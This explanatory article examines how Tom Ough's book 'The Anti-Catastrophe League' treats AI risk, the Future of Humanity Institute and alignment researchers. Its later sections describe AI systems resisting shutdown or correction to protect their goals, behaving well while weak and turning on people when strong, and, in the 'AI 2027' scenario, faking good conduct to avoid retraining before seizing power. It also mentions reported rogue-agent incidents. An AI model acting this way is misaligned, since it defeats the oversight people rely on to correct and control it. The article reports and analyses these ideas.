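# How Tom Ough's "The Anti-Catastrophe League" portrays AI risk and the people who work on it

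## The book, its author and the place of AI in it

*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) is a work of narrative non-fiction by the British journalist Tom Ough about people who try to prevent global disasters. Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published it in hardback on 17 July 2025, at 336 pages and £22, with the subtitle "The pioneers and visionaries on a quest to save the world". A paperback followed on 16 July 2026. Its subjects include asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and ageing, and Ough covers most of them through interviews with people who work on them. In the longer version of the blurb, which booksellers carry, the publisher compares the book to the work of the humorous reporter Jon Ronson and to *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and biotechnology by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Ough first proposed the title "The Doom Busters",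 a pun on the war film *The Dam Busters*, but his agent advised him to find one that did not depend on knowing 1950s cinema.

The introduction defines the book's two main concepts. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity survives it. An existential risk, or X-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A volcanic winter that starved a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* lists four kinds of existential catastrophe distinguished by Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who did most to establish the idea: extinction, permanent stagnation, technological progress that takes a fatally flawed form, and ruin after a period of success.

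### The "league"

The Anti-Catastrophe League is not a real organisation. Steven Poole's Spectator review, *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), describes the name as a conceit that turns everyone who studies catastrophic risks into one "global society of superhero boffins". Ough's subjects work for different employers on different hazards, and many have probably never met. They include Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear material that post-Soviet Russia had lost control of, and David Denkenberger, who plans how to feed people after a disaster that darkens the sky.

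The book's title groups people who worry about future AI systems with the NASA team that changed an asteroid's course in 2022 and with Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in negotiating the last nuclear arms deal with Russia. The NASA team can point to a measured change of orbit, and Gottemoeller to a signed treaty. Researchers preparing for machines far more capable than people have no comparable result yet, and their critics dispute whether the danger is real at all. The shared title may lead readers to give the AI researchers some of the credit that the others have earned, though it does not settle that dispute.

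Much of the league shares a background. In a Goodreads review of the book, Matthew Tortora describes its members as a loose group of effective altruists, rationalists, longtermists, AI researchers and diplomats. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In Chapter 8, Ough traces it in part to a 2009 meeting between the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, who went on to found Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give away a tenth of their earnings. Those members have pledged more than $1.4 billion, according to Edge's profile *Toby Ord*. Rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and took an early interest in the dangers of AI.

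Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, anything that might cut it short matters enormously, even if it is unlikely. Effective altruists first focused on poverty in the developing world. As technologies such as AI advanced, Ough writes, the movement took up longtermism and spent several years shifting its money and talent towards existential risk. This is why the same people and funders appear in chapters on quite different hazards.

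### The chapters

Readers need three more terms for the AI chapters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. (Ough once expands the abbreviation as "advanced general intelligence", which is not the usual form.) Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

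Ough summarized the book's contents in *AMA* (Tremlett and Ough, 2025), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The table is based on that summary.

| Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test | Asteroids, from a period in early 19th-century France when it was unfashionable to believe in them to the NASA deflection of 2022 |
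| 2. A Raging Star | Solar storms, with John Kappenman, who thinks civilisation would struggle to recover from a bad one and whom other people doubt |
| 3. Stoppering a Supervolcano | Anders Sandberg, a futurist, on tampering with supervolcanoes to prevent a volcanic winter |
| 4. "We Will Die, But We Will Sink Them All!" | Nuclear weapons and arms control, with some comparison to AI |
| 5. Feeding the Benighted | Food supply after a nuclear, volcanic or asteroid winter |
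| 6. Tearing off the Hairshirt | Climate change, nuclear power, fuel made from air, solar geoengineering |
| 7. Supercritical | Geothermal power and very deep drilling |
| 8. The Misfit Prodigy | The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024 |
| 9. Disease X | A pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, and defences such as germ-killing far-ultraviolet light |
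| 10. The West Siberian Hat Factory – and Worse | Bioweapons programmes, and diplomacy to head off pandemics |
| 11. The Race for Alignment | The growth of alignment research, from FHI's early influence to current technical work |
| 12. Poking the Shoggoth | AI governance, from insider accounts of 10 Downing Street and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| 13. Whistleblowers | Whistleblowing, with Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario |
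| 14. The Methuselarity | Ageing and longevity research |

(The shoggoth in the title of Chapter 12 is a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. AI researchers use it as a half-joking image of what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner.)

AI is the main subject of Chapters 11, 12 and 13, and a large part of Chapter 8. With four of the fourteen chapters, it is the book's biggest topic, ahead of natural hazards with three and pandemics and energy with two each. Most of the book is still about other subjects, and geothermal power gets as many chapters to itself as AI governance does. Before reaching FHI, a reader goes through seven chapters on asteroids, storms, volcanoes, bombs, famine and energy, and sees several cases in which a danger that once sounded fanciful turned out to deserve attention. The three consecutive AI chapters come late in the book, and Ough follows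 them with a final chapter on ageing, "the one that'll get us all in the end".

Counting chapters both overstates and understates AI's share of the book. Chapter 8 fills 32 pages, while the introduction, fourteen chapters and conclusion average no more than 19, since the notes to Chapter 8 already begin on page 304. But a good part of the chapter is about the personalities at FHI and its quarrel with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. AI also comes up outside its own chapters. In Chapter 4, Ough compares its development with that of nuclear weapons. He has also written separately for Prospect on whether AI could make the next pandemic deadlier, although his summary of the book's two pandemic chapters doesn't mention AI.

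Chapter 8 is also the only chapter that anyone can read free and in full, because Bostrom hosts it on his personal website with Ough's permission. The public sources for the rest are Ough's summary, his answers to readers' questions, the reviews and the publicity, which contain little about the AI chapters. The summary gives each of them a sentence or two, enough to show whom Ough interviewed and the order of his topics, but not how he argues. Poole adds that the book "excitedly" tells how Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, created the AI Safety Institute (the body's name until February 2025). The longer blurb advertises a meeting with "AI mind readers", presumably the researchers in Chapter 11 who try to work out what happens inside AI models. The conclusion is titled "Existential Hope", and Ough declined to reveal its contents when asked, in effect, for a synopsis.

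In Chapter 8, Ough promises to tell the story of the AI safety community in Chapter 13. But according to his own summary, that story is in Chapter 11, and Chapter 13 is about whistleblowers. This small inconsistency suggests that the plan of the book changed as he wrote it.

### Ough's career and his ties to the field

Ough worked at The Telegraph for nearly seven years as a commissioning editor and writer, and has also worked at The Times. HarperCollins describes him as "one of the first British journalists" to cover the danger from AI, and dates that work to 2016.

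That date does not quite fit with Chapter 8, where Ough describes a "breathless young newspaper reporter" (identified in a footnote as "Me") who visited FHI and compared it to "the School of Athens taking place in an IT support office". He says the visit took place in the same year as one by the writer who profiled Bostrom for The New Yorker, which published the profile in November 2015. The chapter's notes don't cite Ough's own article, so its date remains uncertain. Both accounts could be right if he visited in 2015 and the newspaper printed the piece early the next year. His time at The Telegraph is consistent with a visit in either year, since he left in 2022 and so must have joined in about 2015.

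Whichever year is correct, "one of the first" is only loosely true. Sophie McBain had already reported from FHI for the New Statesman in September 2014, in *Apocalypse soon*. She watched academics crowd around whiteboards to argue over whether superintelligent computers could wipe out humanity. But Ough was still early, writing about AI as a threat some six years before ChatGPT made it an everyday subject for newspapers.

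After The Telegraph, Ough moved into research on global catastrophic risks, according to the notes to Peter Ottsjö's *#37 The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a podcast interview about the book. HarperCollins's author note describes him as working for an unnamed philanthropic advice organisation that looks for and funds the best solutions to the most severe problems. An undated Works in Progress profile, *Tom Ough*, lists him as a consultant to four bodies. Effective Giving and Longview advise donors who want their money to do as much good as possible, and both are part of the effective altruism world. The Swift Center produces forecasts, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

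In 2024 the magazine Asterisk published Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, which he later extended into Chapter 8. Works in Progress ran his long article on geothermal energy, the subject of Chapter 7. He is now a senior editor at UnHerd, an online magazine of culture and opinion, where his 2025 articles include one on the chipmaker Nvidia and another on Chinese futurism. He also co-hosts *Anglofuturism*, a podcast about a technologically ambitious Britain.

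The publisher treats these connections as a selling point and calls Ough "embedded in this field", but they also bear on how far readers can trust his portrait. He has worked for organisations that steer money towards some of the causes he describes, and he has friends among the people who pursue them. He refers to "my friends at the Meaning Alignment Institute", a group concerned with AI and human values. One of the warmest reviews on Goodreads is by a reader called Gavin, who calls him a "cheerful embedded observer" and discloses that they are friends. In his session with Tremlett, Ough named ARIA and the AI Security Institute among recent successes of British government. ARIA is on his list of consultancies, and Chapter 12 is partly about the institute.

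None of this makes any particular statement in the book false, and Ough's closeness to his subjects got him material that an outsider probably would not have had. For chapter 8, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, let him see his resignation letter, which criticised Bostrom's management. Other former staff spoke freely about the institute's last years, some of them anonymously. But the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and Oxford answered a detailed list of questions with the statement it had already issued when FHI closed. Ough tells his readers this, and he quotes an academic from another department on the philosophers' low regard for the institute. Even so, his account of why FHI closed relies mostly on the memories of people who worked there.

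The subjects of the chapter seem content with it. The Future of Humanity Institute's memorial website lists both the Asterisk article and the chapter among its resources on the institute's history, and Bostrom chose to host the chapter. This doesn't mean that Ough flattered them. The chapter includes Cotton-Barratt's complaints, a former FHI scholar's view that much of the institute's research was poor, and quotations from a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996.

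## The researchers and institutions the book profiles

In his session with Tremlett, Ough took a question from an Effective Altruism Forum reader about how to explain the movement's ideas to outsiders. He recommended telling stories about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake, as briefly as one would in a pub. Chapter 8, a history of the Future of Humanity Institute, follows that advice closely.

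The book's central character is Nick Bostrom. Ough introduces him as a Swedish teenager who took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing in 1989 and came away determined to devote his life to study. As FHI's director, he worked at night, drank a home-made smoothie of cabbage, cauliflower, carrot, lime and olive oil, and kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard, using a formula he never explained. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, says she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. She would find him sitting so still that she thought a bomb could go off without his noticing. An unnamed former colleague says Bostrom seemed to stand out from the other researchers only when they were all in discussion.

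Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who started at FHI in January 2006, provides most of the book's comedy. He and Bostrom lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, in a house where a mouse evaded every humane trap. Sandberg accidentally killed it while throwing out rubbish and buried it behind the Ashmolean Museum. His office held a Terminator skull and a collection of chemical elements, and he often failed to reach it in the morning because somebody had stopped him to explain an idea.

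Toby Ord is the saint of the chapter. He pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and a younger colleague, Fin Moorhouse, calls him "the real deal". In the summer of 2022, when much of the building was travelling to the Bahamas to plan philanthropy with the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. (Ough dates the collapse of Bankman-Fried's empire to October of that year. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.)

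Ough gives a few sentences and a footnote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about superintelligence before almost any academics took the subject seriously. In the footnote, Ough calls him a "lordly essayist" who left high school to teach himself, and includes one of Yudkowsky's crushing put-downs. In the main text, Ough writes that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI turned to terror, and that a chapter he wrote with Bostrom brought his ideas into academia. Ough promises to return to Yudkowsky later but doesn't mention him when summarizing the remaining chapters.

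Ough is fairly careful about whether his stories are true. In the Asterisk article that became this chapter, he stated as fact that the young Bostrom had once done stand-up comedy; in the book, he calls it only "internal FHI legend". But the praise for Bostrom's mind comes almost entirely from people who chose to work with him. Ough shows that clever people found him extraordinary, but says much less about whether they were right to agree with him about AI.

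### FHI from 2005 to 2024

The institute began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who lived on his own island in Bermuda. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. According to institute lore, the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

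*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an official history by Sandberg (2024) that he admits is not unbiased, reports that Martin's school at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was funding it. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

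The book's success brought FHI much more money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the later grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, with desks wherever they would fit.

Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his researchers as jewels and wanted to build a setting in which they could shine with few distractions. They had no teaching duties and came under less and less pressure to publish in journals. But Sandberg says the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI used contracts of two or three years to part with people who hadn't worked out. It offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of those it hired.

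The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stopped growing in late 2020. Ough writes that the university froze its hiring, while Sandberg and FHI's closing statement say the Faculty of Philosophy froze both hiring and fundraising. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In January 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated his 1996 email, and he returned that August. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, found out in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

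### Who was to blame

FHI's staff blamed Oxford's bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's more serious example is a Covid-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led during the first wave. Kulveit wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. The expansion never happened, although a donor offered the money. The university would have found the donation too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed outside software engineers.

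Others thought FHI had brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" while he was there. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who communicated too little with staff. He also said that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

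Sandberg's admissions are the most telling, since he stayed at FHI to the end and plainly loved it. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics to keep a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it made several serious missteps in communicating with the rest of Oxford. He also thinks it failed to replace its informal early structure gracefully as it grew. Ough takes the joke about the 308 emails from the same document but leaves these admissions out.

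The book is also a little kinder to FHI's management than the article was. In Asterisk, Ough wrote near the start that insiders regarded the institute as needlessly difficult to deal with, "perhaps to its own ruin". The chapter omits that remark, along with a story about a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. It also omits Bostrom's comment to Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The book is harsher on the quality of FHI's research, because Ough added criticisms from the former research scholar Carla Cremer.

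Several FHI staff told Ough that relations with the faculty got worse after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Nobody from the faculty answers any of the charges on the record, so some of the gravest remain suspicions. FHI staff believed that the faculty meant the freeze to throttle them and that it sabotaged a plan to move the institute to the physics department, but the chapter contains no document or witness to confirm either. Ough himself assumes that Oxford meant to replace FHI with the Human-Centered AI Lab, which it announced in the same faculty within four months.

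The evidence supports a more ordinary explanation, that the faculty and FHI wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An institute with that outlook needed unusually good relations with its hosts, and by Sandberg's account FHI didn't have them. In a 2019 brainstorming session on existential risks to FHI itself, many of its staff suggested some version of administrative trouble.

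### What Ough credits to FHI

Ough credits FHI with a large part in three fields. In alignment, he writes, its researchers were among the first to do empirical work as well as theory. His examples include a widely used test of whether AI models answer truthfully, which Owain Evans built with two research scholars. In AI governance, he points to GovAI and to dozens of former staff who now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. He also says FHI gave an early push to research on digital sentience, the possibility that future AI systems will have feelings that matter morally.

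Other records support the general picture. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes weekly meetings with researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI company, and monthly seminars that alternated between London and Oxford. That year Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau published a method for interrupting certain learning systems without them learning from the interruptions. Sandberg mentions a programme on digital sentience under the philosopher Robert Long, and a paper that assessed existing AI systems against neuroscientific theories of consciousness.

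Ough thinks that AI governance and the study of digital sentience would have come about without FHI, but that the world would have had even fewer trained people and would have noticed the dangers of rogue and misused AI later. He therefore credits FHI mainly with a head start. He doesn't say how long that head start was or offer much evidence for it, and such evidence would be hard to find. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012, is an obvious comparison, but its founding executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI. Sandberg is more modest than Ough, noting that FHI was often not the only early actor and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building these fields.

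If FHI made people worry about AI sooner, it may also have made them want to build it sooner. Ough allows that company bosses such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who admired *Superintelligence*, might have been less alert to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom himself says it is too early to tell what effect the institute has had.

### A claim checked: reinforcement learning from human feedback

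Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, "after a period at FHI", helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which now underlies every major large language model. In this method, people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs and choose the better one, and developers train a second model to predict people's choices. The system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

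*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, is usually credited with making the method practical. The researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games; its use on language models came later. Human judges compared clips one or two seconds long. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no ready-made score existed.

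None of the six authors listed FHI as an affiliation. Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown listed Google Brain and noted that he had done the work at OpenAI.

The evidence supports Ough's wording for Leike. FHI hired him in 2016, according to its review for that year, and he then moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI research associate. He still had that title in March 2018, when Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced him on their careers podcast in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*.

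The evidence that Christiano spent time at FHI before the 2017 paper is weaker. The AI evaluator METR's biography, *Paul Christiano*, credits him with leading the research for the paper and doesn't mention FHI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Paul Christiano* lists him as an FHI research associate but gives no dates, so it can't show that he was there before the paper. Ough named only Leike in his article for Asterisk, then added Christiano for the book without giving a source in the notes.

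"Helped create" is also generous to both men. Christiano and colleagues write that others had already explored the basic approach, and present their main contribution as scaling it up to modern deep learning. FHI doesn't seem to have claimed the paper. Sandberg leaves it out of his account of the institute's alignment work, and it isn't on the closing website's list of key papers. FHI did employ one of the main authors shortly before he did the work, when few other places would have hired someone to think about AI safety. That counts as influence, but less than most readers will infer from Ough's sentence.

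Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined its rival Anthropic. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the American government's AI testing body. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee.

### Alignment researchers, officials and a whistleblower

According to Ough's outline for Tremlett, chapter 11 begins with FHI's influence on early alignment research. It then moves on to Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, who work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Ough next turns to Buck Shlegeris, who left interpretability to work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to have bad aims.

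That order matches how the field has developed. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025, after the book came out, he said he no longer expected the most ambitious version of interpretability to succeed. He doubted that researchers would ever understand a model's thinking deeply and reliably enough to be sure it was safe, though he still thought partial understanding was useful. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that has done much of the early work on control.

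In Chapter 12 Ough relies on insiders from 10 Downing Street and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. In February 2025 the Labour government changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. Ministers added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its main job is still to test advanced models and study how to make them safer.

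Ough praised AISI to Forum readers for having "existed outside the normal bureaucratic structures". FHI's staff would probably have recognised the point. But he again relies mainly on insiders, this time people who had helped to run the government project he describes. Their accounts are better evidence of how officials made their decisions than of whether the institute has made anyone safer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the whistleblower of Chapter 13, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it, even though he risked losing shares that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. In June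 he joined other current and former staff of AI companies in an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about the technology's dangers. He then founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*.

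## How the book explains the danger of AI

For two decades, Bostrom had been describing the danger that worried Kokotajlo. In Chapter 8, Ough explains it through a thought experiment, a fable and a sentence about humanity's "final act", spread among stories of life at FHI.

### The paperclip maximiser

In the thought experiment, somebody asks a powerful AI system to improve the output of a paperclip factory. The system can improve itself, and it does so because a more capable system will make more paperclips. Its goal has no stopping point, so without any malice it goes on to turn the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into places for making paperclips.

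Ough quotes Bostrom for the ending, but his endnote mistakenly leads to Bostrom's paper on whether we live in a computer simulation. The passage comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. There, a superintelligence ends up with making paperclips as its top goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake in designing its goals, not because a factory owner gave it orders. Bostrom adds that such a system would resist with all its might any attempt to change its goal.

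In Ough's version, the trouble starts with a badly chosen instruction, and the person who gave it can usually give another, whereas in Bostrom's the mistake is in the machine's goal, and the machine will resist attempts to change it. Readers of Chapter 8 may well wonder why nobody at the factory switches the machine off, which Ough doesn't explain.

### The sparrows and the owl

*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. In Ough's retelling, a one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle warns that they will come to ruin unless they first learn to tame owls, but the others ignore the warning and set out to find an owl egg. Ough stops there, noting that Bostrom marked the fable as unfinished.

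Ough leaves out the best argument and the last scene of the fable, which is told in full in Bostrom (2014), *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. Pastus, the elder bird, replies to Scronkfinkle that taming an owl sounds exceedingly difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so the flock should start with the egg. After the others fly off, two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find that it is as difficult as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practise on, but they carry on, afraid that the flock will return with an egg before they have finished.

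Those few sparrows represent the people Ough is writing about. Their presence makes the fable a story about both an ignored warning and a dilemma for alignment researchers, who could do little practical work before capable AI existed and may have little time once it does.

Ough sums up Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a warning that creating superintelligent AI is likely to be our final act, "for good or ill". It could be final because we go extinct or because AI does our work for us. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence might be the last invention people ever need to make, since it would be better than them at inventing, and he thought it could end disease and poverty. Ough returns to this hopeful possibility when he discusses *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's 2024 book about a world in which AI has gone well. Bostrom told him that the book did not reflect any fundamental change in his thinking.

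### The argument behind the stories

The paperclip and sparrow examples have an argument behind them, which Bostrom (2012) set out as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* and developed two years later in *Superintelligence*. Poole, who dismisses fear of an AI apocalypse in his review, complains of "science-fictional argumentation", and a reader who knew only the examples might agree with him.

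The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve almost any goal, including counting grains of sand. He allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

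One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist, and move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them. His FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

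Neither man's argument shows that the AI people build will have strange goals. Bostrom thought a machine that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one with humane values. That claim looks weaker now that companies train their models on vast amounts of human writing.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain subgoals, because those subgoals help with almost anything. Bostrom discusses five:

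- staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goal
- keeping its present final goal, since an agent with a different goal would stop working towards this one
- becoming more intelligent
- acquiring better technology
- acquiring more resources

The first two explain why the paperclip machine would not let anyone switch it off or correct it. Giving it a modest goal might not help either. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as the extra checks didn't set back any of its goals.

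He also concludes that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. An agent may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation serves its goal, then turn on them when it no longer does.

| Premise | What Ough does with it in Chapter 8 |
|---|---|
| AI that matches or exceeds people is on its way | States it ("AGI is coming, and time is short") but gives no evidence |
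| An AI system could improve itself | States it as a condition: "if" the system is able to |
| High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals | Implies it through the paperclip example |
| Most goals give an agent a reason to gather resources | Implies it, since the machine takes over the Earth |
| Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown or correction | Omits it |
| Developers don't yet know how to give AI the goals they intend | Implies it through owl-taming, without saying why it is hard |
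| One system could become too powerful for any rival to stop | Implies it, then quotes a critic who doubts it |

Chapter 8 vividly depicts the danger of AI but gives few of the reasons for expecting it. The chapter is a history of an institute, and Ough may explain more in Chapter 11.

### Baum's objection

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, told Ough that the paperclip maximiser belongs to an outmoded style of forecast. AI now seems to be heading towards many systems, he said, rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over the world. But he thought it "a little harsh" to call the forecast a mistake, because there was hardly any meaningful AI when Bostrom made it. He added that the technology might change direction and make FHI's ideas seem correct again.

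Bostrom had partly anticipated him in 2012, when he wrote that an agent facing equally powerful rivals might not find it worth grabbing resources, and that such rivalry complicated the argument in ways nobody fully understood.

Baum's objection concerns both how many AI systems there will be and how independently they will act, and evidence from 2026 supports him on the first more than the second. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could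 complete doubling every four months, and the November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. OpenAI has also begun to report misbehaviour by its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers the first six reports under a new disclosure framework, released in September. Four more followed in October, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. AI has therefore become much more like the independent agent that Bostrom imagined, but several companies run such agents in great numbers, as Baum expected, and none of these incidents resembled an attempt to take over the world.

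### The comparison with nuclear weapons

According to the summary in Tremlett and Ough, Ough tells in Chapter 4 how low-budget science "snowballed into the most powerful weapons ever created" and notes some parallels and differences with the development of AI, which the summary doesn't list. Chapter 8 links nuclear weapons and AI through FHI, which named rooms after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, whose stories Ough tells at greater length in Chapter 4. Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly guessed that an apparent American missile attack was a computer glitch. Arkhipov vetoed the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

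The parallel with nuclear weapons is strongest for the race between countries. Each side in an arms race may build something it considers dangerous because it fears that the other will have it first, and a treaty like the one Gottemoeller negotiated can help. The parallel is weaker for the danger Bostrom describes, because a warhead has no goals of its own and arms control only has to restrain the people who own it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could slow the development of AI, but researchers would still have to work out how to control it.

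### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors tell a detailed story of how AI might overtake humanity within about three years. Kokotajlo went through it step by step with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

In early 2027, AI agents become good enough to take over the work of software engineers. Programming gets faster, which speeds up AI research, and by the third quarter of the year the leading American company has fully automated that research. AI systems manage one another in a kind of company within the company, while the human staff watch the numbers go up. Superintelligence follows within months.

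Meanwhile the systems have developed the wrong goals. The company grades them on how impressive their research is and adds some training in honesty, but it can't look inside them to check that they are honest, so it can only correct the lies it catches. The systems come to pursue successful research, cooperation with their own copies and appearing good. They also learn to behave as the company wants, because it would otherwise retrain them and they would lose these goals. This is Bostrom's point about agents protecting their goals, except that these goals are a by-product of training, whereas in his paperclip example someone gives the machine its goal.

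Then researchers at the company notice warning signs, and the story splits. In one ending, the company chooses a quick fix that only hides the problem. Competition with China pushes governments to give AI control of more of the economy and armed forces. The systems wait until they have enough power and then kill everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and fixes the problem properly. The AI stays obedient, goods become abundant, and almost nobody has a job. Kokotajlo sees a danger there too, because whoever controls the AI would no longer depend on ordinary people for wealth or military strength.

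The scenario is also relevant to Baum's objection, because its bad ending involves a great many AI systems, in at least two countries, and having so many of them doesn't protect anyone.

Douthat's main doubt was about speed. He said robot factories need land, supply chains and permits, and he would bet on five to ten years between designing a robot plumber and mass-producing it. Kokotajlo answered that America turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years during the Second World War, and that superintelligent planners could do such things faster. The example shows how fast a determined government can move, but it is less useful for judging whether governments would give machines the same freedom, which the bad ending depends on.

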